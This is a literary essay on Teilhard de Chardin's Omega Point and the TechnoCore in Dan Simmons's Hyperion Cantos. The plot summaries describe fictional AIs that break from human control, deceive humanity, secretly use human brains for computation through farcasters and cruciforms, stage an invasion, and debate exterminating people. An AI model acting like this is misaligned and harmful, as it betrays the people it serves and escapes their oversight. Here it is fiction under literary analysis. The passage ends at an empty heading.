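# Teilhard de Chardin and artificial intelligence in Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos

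## Teilhard's Omega Point and Simmons's four novels

The Hyperion Cantos is a series of four science fiction novels by the American writer Dan Simmons (1948–2026): *Hyperion* (1989), *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997). In one strand of the plot, the TechnoCore, a society of artificial intelligences, is trying to build a god. Simmons set that project beside an older idea from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard believed that evolution leads towards a final union of all consciousness in God, which he called the Omega Point. Simmons's characters know Teilhard by name, and one of them, the Jesuit Paul Duré, shares his belief in the Omega Point.

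### Teilhard's argument

Teilhard became a priest in 1911 and studied fossils as a scientist. In 1925 he lost his teaching post at the Institut Catholique in Paris, and he spent most of the next twenty years in China. Both his order, the Jesuits, and the Holy Office, the Vatican department that policed doctrine, investigated him. Grumett and Bentley print the six statements he had to sign in *Teilhard de Chardin, Original Sin, and the Six Propositions*. He wrote his main book in Peking between June 1938 and June 1940, according to the dates at the end of its epilogue, *The Christian Phenomenon* (1955). Jesuit leaders forbade him to publish it. The book came out in French in 1955, the year he died, and Bernard Wall's English translation, *The Phenomenon of Man* (1959), followed.

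Teilhard de Chardin's *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) starts from a claim that many readers will find hard to accept, that all matter has an inner side, a "within", as well as the outer side that physicists measure. Consciousness is plain to see only in human beings, so scientists had treated it as an oddity. Teilhard instead reasons about it as physicists did about radium, whose radioactivity they took as a clue to matter in general rather than the quirk of one abnormal substance. By "consciousness" he means anything from the faintest inner perception to human thought.

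Teilhard next proposes what he calls the law of complexity and consciousness, which holds that a more developed consciousness always goes with a richer and better organised structure. Complexity in this sense has little to do with size. Grumett (2007), in *Teilhard de Chardin's Evolutionary Natural Theology*, quotes a definition in which Teilhard counts the links between a thing's parts as well as the parts themselves, so that a living creature is more complex than a star. This lets Teilhard describe the history of the universe as a passage from very many simple things to fewer, highly complex ones. He supposes that two forms of energy drive the passage. "Tangential" energy ties a thing to others on its own level and is roughly what physicists mean by energy. "Radial" energy draws it towards greater complexity.

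At some point consciousness turned back on itself and became thought. Teilhard ranks this event with the origin of life, because it gave the Earth a new layer. Geologists already spoke of the biosphere, the envelope of living things. Outside and above it he places the noosphere, the layer of shared human thought, from the Greek for mind. (The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the English edition and admired it, complained that Teilhard never settled whether the word meant thinking people and their relations or the body of thought they live in.)

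Before humans, evolution branched as species split and grew further apart. Teilhard says that with humans the branches begin to grow back together, like meridians that part at one pole and meet at the other. People migrate, marry across groups, trade and exchange ideas, and because the Earth is a sphere, a growing population has nowhere to spread except into itself. He expects the result to be a single thinking envelope around the planet, "a sort of super-consciousness". He argues that converging lines must meet somewhere, and that if evolution has been a rise of consciousness from the start, it ought to end in a supreme consciousness. He calls this meeting point Omega.

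This argument is weak as a proof because it extends a trend to its limit and assumes that nothing will interrupt it. Teilhard considers comets, microbes, sterility and war, but dismisses them because the universe would be absurd if humanity failed, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, a sympathetic essay for people who want to enhance human beings with technology, finds this principle hard to defend and attributes Teilhard's confidence to religious faith. Teilhard partly concedes this in the epilogue, where he identifies Omega with the Christian God and admits that he would hardly have dared to form the hypothesis if he had not already been a believer.

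Grumett grants that later research has largely superseded the fossil work behind Teilhard's idea of convergence, but he points to evidence Simon Conway Morris has since gathered that evolution repeatedly produces similar forms. He also corrects the common mistake of treating Teilhard as a strict Darwinian. Teilhard thought that natural selection worked together with an inner drive to invent, an idea he traced to Lamarck, and that this drive had become decisive in human beings.

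### What kind of God Omega is

For the novels, the soundness of the argument matters less than the God that Teilhard reaches by it.

Teilhard's Omega is personal, an idea he knew went strongly against the taste of his time. He thought educated people had come to see the self as small and temporary, and to believe that the universe began and would end in an impersonal energy. He argued that a universe that has been producing consciousness all along must have at its summit the best thing in consciousness, the power to be centred on oneself and say "I".

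Teilhard also insists that people stay distinct in Omega, with "each particular consciousness remaining conscious of itself at the end of the operation". He holds that union differentiates, so that the cells of a body or the members of a society become more distinct by belonging together, and he thinks the same of souls. He therefore rejects the kind of pantheism in which a person merges with the whole like a drop in the ocean. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to the followers of Marx, that people survive well enough in the ideas, discoveries and works of art they leave behind. He thinks keeping only those would be "a colossal wastage", and that Omega has to gather the persons themselves as well.

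Love joins them, and Teilhard means by love an attraction between beings that he finds, in rudimentary form, even in molecules. He was writing with the mass movements of the 1930s in mind. Communism and National Socialism had organised millions of people but produced, in his phrase, the ant-hill instead of brotherhood. He blames the grounds on which people had united, rather than union itself. They had come together for reasons such as defending a material position or opening up a new industry, and he thinks contact of that sort turns people into parts of a machine. He argues that only love joins people by what is deepest in them, and that there has to be someone at the summit because nobody can love an anonymous number.

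The last and strangest feature of Omega is that it already exists, and this is the feature that matters most when we turn to Simmons's machines. Teilhard calls it half the truth to see Omega as a supermind that emerges as minds accumulate and organise themselves. He argues that love needs its object to be present now, and that a centre that rested on matter would perish with the planet. Omega is therefore the last term of the evolutionary series but also stands outside it, drawing evolution on from ahead. Teilhard lists its attributes as autonomy, actuality, irreversibility and transcendence. On this account, human beings can work towards Omega but cannot manufacture it.

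People can also refuse Omega. Teilhard imagines the end of the world as the moment when mind detaches from the Earth and rests wholly on God, and he describes two ways it could happen. In one, hatred and disease have dwindled and the noosphere converges in peace. In the other, evil has grown alongside good, and the noosphere splits between those who accept Omega and those who do not, so that only part of it reaches God. He prefers the first but does not rule out the second.

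### Teilhard on computing machines

Teilhard wrote about electronic computers, though only in passing. His fullest remarks are in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, an essay he dates to January 1947 in its sequel, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*. He writes that other animals turned their limbs into tools they could not put aside, whereas humans kept their hands free and made tools outside the body. Each new machine now depends on all the others, he argues, and they tend to form "a single, vast, organized mechanism". In his view, radio and television already link people in a kind of common awareness, and computers relieve the brain of drudgery and speed up thought. He sees all of this as the growth of a "super-Brain", and even welcomes unemployment caused by machines because it frees people for research.

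Steinhart collects these passages, along with a friendly mention of the "young science of cybernetics", and presents Teilhard as an early thinker about the Singularity, the point at which accelerating technology would carry human intelligence beyond its present limits. This reading has some merit, but Steinhart reaches it partly by replacing Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation" throughout, as he acknowledges. His quotation also omits a phrase about the "insidious growth" of computers, though "insidious" is only one adjective in a translation and the passage as a whole is warm. The larger problem is that no machine in Teilhard's essay thinks for itself. The thinking units of his super-Brain are people, and he states that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness has yet appeared on Earth.

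The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler went further than Teilhard. According to Steinhart, they proposed in 1986 that a collapsing universe would end as an infinitely powerful computer, able to run every human being again as a program, and they also called this the Omega Point. (Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is evidence against such a collapse.) This computational version of the Omega Point was in print three years before *Hyperion*.

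The Vatican's objections to Teilhard were doctrinal and did not concern computers. The Holy Office's *Monitum on the Writings of Fr. Teilhard de Chardin, SJ* (1962), a formal warning dated 30 June, did not judge his science but said his books contained "ambiguities and indeed even serious errors" that offended Catholic doctrine. In 1981 some newspapers interpreted a cardinal's letter for the centenary of Teilhard's birth as a change of position. The Holy See Press Office's communiqué *Teilhard de Chardin* (1981) responded to those reports and reaffirmed the warning, which was still in force when Simmons began to publish the Cantos.

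### The four novels

Teilhard wondered whether humans might one day settle other planets, but judged the chance too remote to dwell on. Simmons sets his novels several centuries from now, when most people live on the many worlds of the Hegemony, an interstellar state. Earth is gone, supposedly swallowed by an artificial black hole. People travel between planets through farcasters, portals that the TechnoCore supplies. The Core's AIs broke away from human control long ago and now run much of the technology the Hegemony depends on. Beyond its borders live the Ousters, humans who have adapted themselves to deep space.

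*Hyperion* borrows its form from Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, in which pilgrims on the way to a shrine tell one another stories. Simmons's seven pilgrims are travelling to the Time Tombs, structures on the planet Hyperion that move backwards through time, and to the Shrike, a killing creature of metal and blades that haunts the Tombs. They draw lots for the order, and six of them get to tell their tales, which are titled on Chaucer's pattern: the Priest's, the Soldier's, the Poet's, the Scholar's, the Detective's and the Consul's. Each tale has its own genre. For example, the Priest's is a horror story in the form of a missionary's journal, while the Detective's is a hard-boiled detective story.

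The first novel stops as the pilgrims approach the Tombs, with an Ouster fleet closing on Hyperion. *The Fall of Hyperion* follows the pilgrims at the Tombs and Meina Gladstone, the head of the Hegemony, as she conducts the war. Its narrator is a cybrid, a body grown from human genes and controlled by an AI personality. His personality is modelled on the poet John Keats. Gladstone learns that the Core is behind the attack on the Hegemony's worlds and that it resides in the farcaster network. She has the farcasters destroyed, which ends the Hegemony and, everyone supposes, the Core.

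*Endymion* opens nearly three centuries later. The Catholic Church now rules through a state called the Pax, and its power depends on the cruciform, a cross-shaped parasite that brings its dead host back to life. The old poet Martin Silenus has rescued a condemned man, Raul Endymion, who must protect a girl named Aenea, the daughter of the pilgrim Brawne Lamia and an earlier Keats cybrid. The two flee the Pax from world to world. In *The Rise of Endymion*, Aenea grows up and teaches people to reach the Void Which Binds, a medium beneath ordinary space that carries memory and empathy. Her enemies in the Church and the Core torture and kill her. People across human space feel her death through the Void, and the Pax collapses.

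Besides a character, Simmons took all four titles and a theme from Keats. Keats began *Hyperion* in 1818, abandoned it, and tried again with *The Fall of Hyperion: A Dream*, which he also left unfinished. Both poems tell how the Titans, the old gods, lose their place to the Olympians. In the first, the sea god Oceanus advises the beaten Titans to accept their defeat, because they had once surpassed what came before them and by eternal law the "first in beauty should be first in might". In the second, a dreamer learns the story from the goddess Moneta. Simmons gives her name to a woman in the Soldier's Tale (*Hyperion*, chapter 2), and his cybrid narrator dreams what happens to the pilgrims. In chapter 3, Silenus is writing a long poem of his own called the *Hyperion Cantos*.

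Keats and Teilhard both describe an ascent, but they differ over what happens to those lower down. Keats's Titans are finished, whereas Teilhard's Omega keeps every person. Teilhard extends that promise only to beings capable of reflective thought. He writes calmly of humanity eliminating or subduing the other animals, and holds that an animal's inner energy sinks back into matter when it dies. He never had to ask what would happen to people if another kind of mind rose above them, because he was sure that life had crossed the threshold of thought only once and that nothing could replace humanity. The Cantos drop that assumption by including, from the outset, a second kind of thinking being, made by humans. Oceanus's advice to the Titans could now apply to humans.

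## How the TechnoCore tries to build a god

### Where the Core came from

By the time of *Hyperion*, the AIs have been independent for more than three centuries, and most people in the Hegemony think the separation went well. The poet Martin Silenus, who slept through it on a slow starship, learns afterward that the Core left human service and then offered its help "as an ally rather than a slave" (*Hyperion*, chapter 3). Besides the farcasters, the AIs now supply the fatline, which carries messages faster than light. They also watch over the data networks and advise the Hegemony's government, though hardly anyone knows where the AIs' machines are.

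The Consul's Tale, in chapter 6, makes the alliance look much worse. The Consul learns from the Ousters that the Big Mistake, the black hole that swallowed Earth, was deliberate. Ahonen (2022), in *Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa*, a Finnish thesis on the AIs of the first novel, concludes that the Core also planned humanity's flight to the stars and has kept people within limits ever since. Only the Ousters, who do without the Core's technology, have gone on changing.

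Simmons first reveals the AIs' ancestry in *The Rise of Endymion*, where Aenea explains it to her followers. *Humanity's Transhuman Future and the Ethics of the Other* (Marszalski, 2015) quotes her reminder that humans made the AIs and, early on, used human DNA to increase their computing power. Aenea therefore counts the AIs as relatives, and calls them, the Ousters and the rest of humanity "orphans in the storm".

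Aenea also traces the Core back to a real experiment called Tierra. The biologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer with short programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processor time. In *Tierra*, Ray (1995) says he aims to "synthesize rather than simulate life". He began with an 80-instruction program that could already reproduce, and hoped for a burst of variety like the one in the Cambrian period that produced most of the main animal groups. Parasites soon appeared, some with only 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts evolved resistance, and later programs captured the parasites' own processor time. In Aenea's account, the AIs of the Core descend from parasites like these and are still parasitic.

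Simmons can't have had Tierra in mind when he began the series, because it first ran in January 1990, after *Hyperion* had come out and two months before *The Fall of Hyperion*. He probably met it in *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly's book about machines that behave like living things, which Simmons acknowledges at the front of *The Rise of Endymion*. He added the Tierra explanation later, but it suits the earlier books surprisingly well, because the Core in those books already does its calculations on someone else's hardware.

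### A mind that can predict everything

Most of what the first novel reveals about the Core's plans comes from the Detective's Tale, in chapter 5. Johnny, the first of the two Keats cybrids, hires the detective Brawne Lamia to investigate his own murder. Someone had briefly cut the link between his body and his AI, which destroyed some of his memories. A hacker helps them break into the Core's data, and Johnny tells Lamia what he has learned.

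The AIs are working on an Ultimate Intelligence, or UI. Johnny expects its motives to be as far beyond the Core as the Core's are beyond humans. When Lamia asks why anyone would want such a thing, he says there is no simple answer, just as there is none for why people have looked for God. But he adds that the Core is more interested in efficiency and in better ways to handle "variables". The UI is supposed to make forecasts, unlike Teilhard's Omega, which gathers persons in love.

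The Core is already good at forecasting. Johnny says that it knows the physical, human and AI future "to a margin of 98.9995 percent" for at least the next two centuries. It's unclear what the percentage measures, and the four decimal places seem partly a joke. Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore* compares the missing 1.0005 percent to skipping only the last episode of the television series *Lost*.

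The Core's predictions are unreliable because its formulae have never been able to incorporate what Johnny calls the Hyperion variable, most likely because of the planet's Time Tombs. Forecasts rely on past and present causes, but the Tombs come from the future and move backwards in time, so some causes of events on Hyperion have not happened yet and cannot be found in data about the present. When the Core tries to look past the opening of the Tombs, it sees two futures, both of which include an interstellar war. In one, AIs rule the galaxy and have sent the Shrike back as a weapon against humans. In the other, the last surviving humans have sent it back against the AIs.

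The Core responds by rebuilding John Keats. The planet is named after his poem, and the AIs hope the poet will help them solve it. They reconstruct his personality by working backwards from his letters, his friends' testimony and especially his verse, and they let it live in a copy of the England and Italy he knew. Johnny, the reconstructed Keats, thinks he matters to them less as a poet than "as poem". Ahonen finds it odd that a society devoted to calculation should stake so much on the death of an English Romantic in Rome. The thesis suggests several explanations, including that the Core has made a comic mistake or is patiently working through every option, however unlikely. The second novel gives another, less innocent explanation.

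### Stables, Volatiles and Ultimates

The AIs disagree about humans, and Johnny sorts them into three camps.

The Stables believe that the Core and humanity need each other to some degree. They have supported the UI project because it gives everyone a reason to wait until "all variables can be factored" before doing anything rash. The Volatiles think that humans have outlived their usefulness and become a threat, and they want to exterminate them. They do not object to the UI. The Ultimates have cared only about the UI for five centuries, and humanity's survival interests them only as far as it affects the project. If Johnny's figures are right, they were already working on their god while the AIs still served humans. They had sided with the Stables because they thought they needed experiments such as the Keats reconstruction. The trouble over Hyperion is now pushing them towards the Volatiles,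 and they use the coming war as an argument for hurrying.

Published summaries disagree about how many factions the Core has. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Simmons, Dan* counts only two, one that thinks the universe needs disorder and one that thinks it needs order. That count is wrong because Johnny names three, and he separates them by what they want to do about humans and the UI rather than by a theory of the universe. The mistake may come from a line a page or so after Johnny's list, where Lamia asks whether "both Core groups" could be mistaken, but she is asking about the two predicted futures.

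*The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons* (Webb, 2019) names the three factions correctly but describes the Ultimates as ready to make way for a negotiated new order. That doesn't match Johnny's description of them as single-minded engineers. It is closer to *The Fall of Hyperion*, where the AIs argue over whether a ruling race should agree to be replaced, the question that faced Keats's Titans. The Ultimates accept that the UI they are creating will supersede them, while the Stables would rather go on existing. But the novels don't go so far as to describe the new order as negotiated.

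### Borrowed brains

A UI needs an enormous amount of computing power, and the second novel reveals that the Core has been getting some of it from human brains. According to Palmer (1999), in *Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza*, people in the Hegemony have been working for the Core, which uses their brains like circuits in a computer, although they believe that the Core works for them.

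A rich citizen's house may have rooms on different planets, joined by farcaster portals. When she walks from dinner on one world to a bedroom on another, the step seems to her to take no time. But the route between the two rooms runs through the Void Which Binds, and the Core has settled in the gaps of the network that crosses it. While she is between rooms, the Core connects to her nervous system and runs a small piece of its own calculation on her neurons. She arrives with no memory of this and nothing missing. The Core does the same to everyone else who uses a portal.

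As an invented example, if 100 billion people each made ten trips a day and the Core used each traveller's brain for a thousandth of a second per trip, it would gain a billion seconds of brain time a day. That equals only about 11,600 brains working around the clock. A neuron also needs roughly a thousandth of a second to fire once, so a real brain could hardly begin a calculation in that time. For the scheme to be worthwhile, the crossing would have to last longer than the traveller notices, or the Core would need some way to hold on to people.

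The TechnoCore uses the cruciform in its attempt to build a god. Simmons introduces this parasite in the Priest's Tale (*Hyperion*, chapter 1), where it seems to be a horror from the planet's past with no obvious link to AIs. It attaches to the chest as a small cross and threads fibres through the host's body and nervous system. The early version resurrects people badly, and the isolated group who have worn it for centuries have become sexless and simple-minded through repeated deaths.

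In *Endymion*, the Church resurrects its members intact and credits a new technology of its own. *The Rise of Endymion* reveals that the Core supplies the cruciforms and uses them to reach the wearers' brains. The Core no longer has to wait for someone to step through a farcaster portal, because believers wear the cruciforms on their chests throughout this life and every later one. Each resurrection also draws energy from the Void and permanently damages it, and the Core murders people when it needs more neural processing power.

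Simmons seems to have planned at least part of this by 1990. Chapter 34 of *The Fall of Hyperion* shows a possible future in which human corpses fill the vast underground labyrinths found on Hyperion and several other worlds. Tropedia, another fan wiki, links the labyrinths to the cruciform, as a place to keep people while the Core uses them as processors. If so, the Core's plan in the later novels is a variation on one that had already failed.

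### Ummon's story and the Shrike

By the second novel Johnny's body is dead, but Lamia carries a copy of his personality in an implant. After the Shrike attacks her at the Tombs, her mind travels with his into the Core, where they question an old and powerful AI named Ummon (chapter 33). Ummon takes his name from a Chinese Zen master and likes to answer in riddles. Nearly everything the first two books reveal about the future of the UI comes from him.

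According to Ummon, the project succeeds. In the far future, the machine Ultimate Intelligence (UI) discovers that it has a rival, a second UI that grew out of human consciousness, and the two go to war. One part of the human UI, called Empathy, doesn't want to fight and flees back in time to hide among people. The machine UI wants it back in the war, where it can be beaten.

The Shrike impales its victims on a gigantic tree of metal thorns, where they suffer without dying. Webb explains that the tree is meant to broadcast so much pain that Empathy cannot bear to stay hidden. Silenus spends part of the novel on the tree, whose thorns may be a simulation fed into the victims through a cord attached to the skull. If so, the tree also runs on human brains. Webb's less innocent explanation for the Keats cybrids is that the Stables built them as a trap, with a body and imagination fine enough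 for Empathy to enter. Neither Keats wants to be a god, and both side with humans.

The bait theory is the best account of the Shrike in the first two books, but plenty of evidence doesn't fit it. The Shrike has a different sender in each of Johnny's two futures. Moneta, the woman who travels with it, tells the soldier Kassad that whoever defeats it in single combat can control it, and she turns out to be working for humanity's future. Webb credits the Ousters with changing its behaviour through the Tombs. In the last two novels it protects Aenea and fights the killers the Core sends after her. Tropedia lists three or four possible senders without really settling on one. Most of this could be reconciled if the machine UI made the Shrike and later lost control of it, but Simmons never quite settles the matter.

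Ummon isn't a neutral source either. He sympathizes with the Stables, who have reason to fear both the Volatiles and replacement by the UI, so it helps him if humans learn what the rest of the Core is doing. At the end of the conversation he destroys Johnny and lets Lamia go, which leaves her free to take his version home.

### The fall of the farcasters

Meanwhile, Gladstone commits the Hegemony's fleets to defend Hyperion from the Ousters, and what look like Ouster forces then attack the undefended central worlds. The Core's advisers offer her an enlarged version of the deathwand, a weapon that kills people by destroying their minds, and urge her to use it on the enemy.

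Three pieces of evidence convince Gladstone that the Core, not the Ousters, is invading the worlds beyond Hyperion. The Consul reaches the Ousters and reports that they have attacked only Hyperion. A naval officer tries to examine a dead "Ouster" from the other fleet, and the body consumes itself, as cybrid bodies do. Finally, the second Keats cybrid, who narrates the novel, appears to Gladstone in a dream after his body has died. He tells her that the Core lives inside the farcaster network, which means she can attack it there.

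Gladstone orders the destruction of every farcaster at once. One of her generals takes the deathwand device into a portal at the moment the network fails, so both are lost. Worlds that relied on the portals for food and government are suddenly years of travel apart. Riots break out, and Gladstone lets a mob kill her.

Webb's summary ends with the Core destroyed, which is how the story stood in 1990. *Endymion* reveals that the Core survived. It had never lived wholly inside the network, and it spent the next three centuries rebuilding its position through the Church. Some of the portals still open for Aenea. SF Encyclopedia says that the destruction of the farcasters "turns out to have been a gimmick", which is a bit harsh. By destroying them, Gladstone stopped the invasion and cut the Core off from billions of brains, which is why it needed the cruciform.

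Simmons can freely revise the earlier books in the later ones because Raul Endymion and his contemporaries know the events of the first two novels from Silenus's poem, the *Cantos*, and Silenus could only write down what people had told him. Aenea corrects the poem as she goes. Ahonen, writing on the first novel, understands the Core to have stolen Old Earth and used it for the Keats experiment, but Aenea says that some other power moved the planet. She is the Core's enemy and has her own reasons for telling the story her way, but events support her on this point, because her party travels to Earth and finds it in the Magellanic Cloud, in the care of beings the Core fears.

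The only machine god in the four novels is the one in Ummon's account of the future. Aenea finally breaks the Core's hold on people by a much less spectacular means than Gladstone's order. Her blood carries something like a virus, and she shares it with her followers in a form of communion. Anyone who drinks the blood gains access to the Void and can no longer carry a cruciform.

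## The Jesuit, the human God and the revision of Teilhard

### Duré's disgrace

Aenea's followers give up the cruciform willingly, but the first person in the Cantos to refuse it is Father Paul Duré, a Jesuit priest and archaeologist. Simmons plainly had Teilhard in mind when he invented Duré. Teilhard lost his teaching post in Paris and spent years digging in China, and Duré's superiors likewise send him away to Hyperion.

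Their offences were different. Teilhard got into trouble for his ideas, whereas Duré faked evidence. On a world called Armaghast he doctored the results of a dig to suggest that something like Christianity had existed there before humans arrived, because he hoped to revive a Church that had shrunk to a few million members. (Teilhard had helped dig at Piltdown, the site of the most famous forged fossil in palaeontology. Some writers have suspected him of a part in that fraud, though the evidence is thin.)

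In this future the Church has made Teilhard a saint, and Duré reveres him. "Saint Teilhard" must have seemed cheeky in 1989, when the Vatican's warning against his books was still in force. It seems less so now that Popes Benedict XVI and Francis have both referred favourably to Teilhard's writings, as the Vatican Observatory points out.

Duré falls into despair even though Saint Teilhard promised that evolution leads to God. Shmoop's *Father Paul Duré* traces his decline through the Priest's Tale (*Hyperion*, chapter 1), most of which is his journal. He is losing his convictions before he leaves for Hyperion. Once there, he writes "There has to be more", and later he decides that his emptiness is only emptiness. Then he finds the Bikura, a lost tribe who live beside a deep canyon and worship a cross that seems to be older than any human settlement on the planet. He thinks he has found genuine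 evidence of the kind he forged on Armaghast.

The crosses are the cruciforms, and the Bikura make sure he gets one. It gives him the bodily resurrection his religion promises, but centuries of it have dulled the Bikura, and he sees from them that this version is worth little. Duré can't cut the parasite out, and the pain becomes unbearable when he tries to leave. So he crucifies himself on a tesla tree, which is native to the planet, stores electricity and discharges it as lightning. He burns, dies and revives there for seven years, until a younger priest, Lenar Hoyt, finds him. When Hoyt touches him, the cruciform falls away and Duré dies.

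In one of the last entries in his journal, he writes that if the Church has to die, it should die bravely and trust in its rebirth in Christ, but the Church does the opposite in the last two novels.

### A God that learns

Hoyt leaves Hyperion wearing two cruciforms, his own and Duré's. When the Shrike kills him in *The Fall of Hyperion*, the body that revives is Duré's. Duré joins the pilgrims at the Time Tombs and gets to know Sol Weintraub, a Jewish scholar whose daughter Rachel has been ageing backwards for twenty-six years and is now a baby with days to live.

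Duré tells Sol that his first sin was the "Socinian heresy", after Socinus, a sixteenth-century Italian. As Duré explains it, this is the belief that God is a limited being who learns and grows as the universe becomes more complex. (The forgery came later. Duré finds it funny that the Church minded the bad science more than the bad theology.)

Such a God has to be limited because he depends on the world for what he is. He can't have planned the universe, since he came out of it, and he can't know the result of choices that nobody has made yet. He also can't promise that things will end well. But nobody needs to ask why he permitted past suffering, because he couldn't have prevented it.

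Teilhard would have recognised part of Duré's view. In *How I Believe* (1934), which *The Cosmo-Mystic* quotes, he writes that evolution makes Christ possible by revealing a summit to the world, and that Christ makes evolution possible by giving it a direction. Duré keeps only the first claim. His God is the summit of evolution, but no God existed at the beginning to give it a direction.

Duré soon hears that his heresy may be literally true. The Shrike pushes him through a portal, and he ends up at the New Vatican, on the planet Pacem. The second Keats cybrid, who goes by Joseph Severn, meets him there in St Peter's. According to Krekeler's detailed reader's summary of the novel, the two men discuss God and what the AI Ummon has revealed about the rival Ultimate Intelligences (UIs). The human UI in Ummon's story has three parts: Intellect, Empathy and the Void Which Binds, which Webb glosses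 as "Quantum Reality". In Krekeler's summary, Ummon treats the human UI as a cosmic accident and compares it to a gluon, the particle that holds the insides of atomic nuclei together.

The three parts echo the Christian Trinity, with Empathy as the Son because it takes human form. Unlike Christ, who came to Earth to suffer, Empathy came to escape a war. The machine UI's plan to catch it is crueler than it first appears, because a tree of suffering strangers can lure only a compassionate god. Empathy could stay safe by hiding, but it would hardly be empathetic to ignore their screams.

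Severn asks Duré who might be carrying Empathy, and Duré asks whether Severn has considered himself. Ummon later tells Severn that he is the one. Severn, dying of tuberculosis in the room in Rome where Keats died, concludes that he isn't. After his death he appears to Brawne Lamia and tells her that her unborn child, Aenea, will be "the One Who Teaches". Simmons suggests that Aenea is Empathy in human form, or something close to it, but the second novel doesn't say so explicitly.

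Sol arrives at a similar idea of God without drawing on Teilhard. For years a voice in his dreams has ordered him to sacrifice Rachel, as God ordered Abraham to sacrifice Isaac, and he has refused. Marszalski points out that the voice eventually asks instead whether Sol can offer her "out of love, if not obedience". He then hands her to the Shrike, and gets her back alive and ageing normally. Sol decides that Abraham had been testing God, who earned Abraham's worship by stopping the knife. He comes to think of love "as hardwired into the structure of the universe as gravity and matter/antimatter", and of a God who is part of that structure and evolves with it. The comparison of love to gravity resembles Teilhard's view that a rudimentary form of love exists in molecules.

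### Pope Teilhard and his successor

Near the end of *The Fall of Hyperion*, Gladstone tells Duré that he is now pope, and he takes the name Teilhard I. Severn warns him in a dream to get to Pacem at once, and he goes before the farcasters fail. As of 1990, the series ended with the makers of the machine god apparently dead and the Catholic Church led by a man who believed in an unfinished God.

The Shrike has removed Duré's own cruciform and left him with Hoyt's. At a farewell party in the book's last chapters, Duré's friends wonder whether Hoyt will come back when Duré dies, and whether Hoyt would then be pope.

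In *Endymion*, the answer to both questions is yes. Hoyt returns, becomes Pope Julius VI, and rebuilds the Church on the cruciform. Random House's authorised excerpt from the start of the fourth novel, *The Rise of Endymion*, opens with the death of Julius XIV, who is the same man. He refuses to have his weak heart repaired, on the principle that a pope should live out his natural span and the cardinals should then elect a new one. They have re-elected him every time, and this is his ninth death in office.

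The principle is less humble than it sounds, because in the later books Hoyt again wears both cruciforms, and his death can bring back either him or Duré. Whenever Duré comes back, the pope's closest allies secretly kill him so that Hoyt can return. Official history records Duré as an antipope, and the Church condemns the teaching of Teilhard, whose name he took. Simmons also revives the Holy Office, the department that investigated the real Teilhard. It regains that name after a thousand years, with "of the Universal Inquisition" added.

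The Church has a practical reason to dislike an evolving God. Teilhard and Duré both place the fulfilment of human life in the future, whereas the Pax already offers resurrection and decides who receives it. A painting in a cardinal's waiting room on Pacem shows the official story, in which Hoyt accepts the first cruciform from an archangel while Satan, who looks like the Shrike, stands by helpless. In fact, the Church has made what The A.V. Club's *Dan Simmons* calls a "secret pact" with the AIs. It lets the Core use believers' brains, and in exchange it grows from a few million members into the government of most of human space. Kirkus Reviews, in its notice of *Endymion*, calls the cruciforms "symbiotes", which is roughly how the Church would describe them, though the Bikura and Aenea's followers would call them parasites.

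The bargain changes how the Pax treats death. Its fastest courier ships kill their crews on every trip, and the Church resurrects them on arrival. Federico de Soya, a priest and starship captain who spends much of *Endymion* hunting Aenea, has died this way many times. In the fourth novel the Pax begins a crusade against the Ousters, and its troops kill Ouster children in their nurseries. De Soya mutinies and gives up his cruciform, as Duré had tried to do.

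### Aenea and the Void Which Binds

The Void Which Binds, one-third of a future God in *The Fall of Hyperion*, is much bigger and much less like a god in *The Rise of Endymion*. It holds the thoughts and feelings of thinking beings, living and dead, and the fan wiki TV Tropes describes it as made of their love and empathy. The novel also uses it to explain religion, saying that people have always half sensed the Void and invented gods, ghosts and messiahs to account for what they felt.

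Aenea teaches people to reach the Void in four stages. They learn the language of the dead, then that of the living. Next they learn to hear what she calls the music of the spheres, and finally to take "the first step", which moves them from one planet to another without a portal. Martin Silenus thinks writers have always dabbled in the first two stages, since they try to hear dead people's thoughts and feel living people's pain. The last stage depends on love, because travellers find their way to a distant place through their love for someone who is there or who was once there with them. Raul Endymion escapes from a death cell this way at the end of the novel. Farcasters also sent people through the Void, but passengers needed no feeling for anyone at the other end and did not know what the Core was doing to them on the way.

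"Choose again", the shortest of the novel's sayings collected on Goodreads' *The Rise of Endymion Quotes*, is the closest Aenea comes to a creed. Marszalski emphasises that she offers her communion as a free choice and doesn't enforce a code. She hopes people will choose variety. She complains that humans have been stuck in a single species since the Cro-Magnons helped to wipe out the Neanderthals. She says they now have a chance "to diversify rapidly", but the Hegemony, the Pax and the Core are all preventing it. The Ousters held much the same view in the second novel, where their spokeswoman tells the Consul that they want "to find unity in diversity" and to spread human life into every kind of environment.

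Aenea probably rejects any final goal for evolution, not only the Core's. In the bluntest line about Teilhard in the novels, which Quotewise reproduces, the Core knows what "Teilhard de Chardin and other sentimentalists refused to acknowledge", that evolution is change and has no goal or direction. On this view, a branch of life succeeds if it adapts to its conditions. The line belongs with the history of the Core that Aenea gives her followers, so it is most likely her own opinion. Since nobody can know something false, the word "knows" implies that the speaker agrees with the Core and thinks Teilhard was wrong.

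The same history applies the idea to empathy. Some of the Core's AIs saw that they could never win an endless contest among parasites, and that to stop it "they needed to evolve into a species capable of empathy". They were desperate to survive, and Simmons is careful not to call them altruists. Empathy here is an adaptation that some creatures need and may or may not acquire, whereas Teilhard thought the universe had been heading towards love from the start.

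Aenea rejects any final goal, for humans as well as machines. She still has strong preferences about where people should go next, and she dies for those preferences, but she thinks people should choose for themselves.

*Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos* (2025), a conference abstract, is therefore only half right when it finds Teilhard's influence in the novels' still-evolving humanity and in their hopes for "human and AI convergence". The novels do show his influence, and Aenea is herself the daughter of a woman and an AI personality. But she wants AIs and humans to live together as different kinds of being, not to converge. A fan theory on TV Tropes has the Core eventually becoming the logical part of the human UI, which would bring back the single final god that Aenea rejects.

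### Four end points

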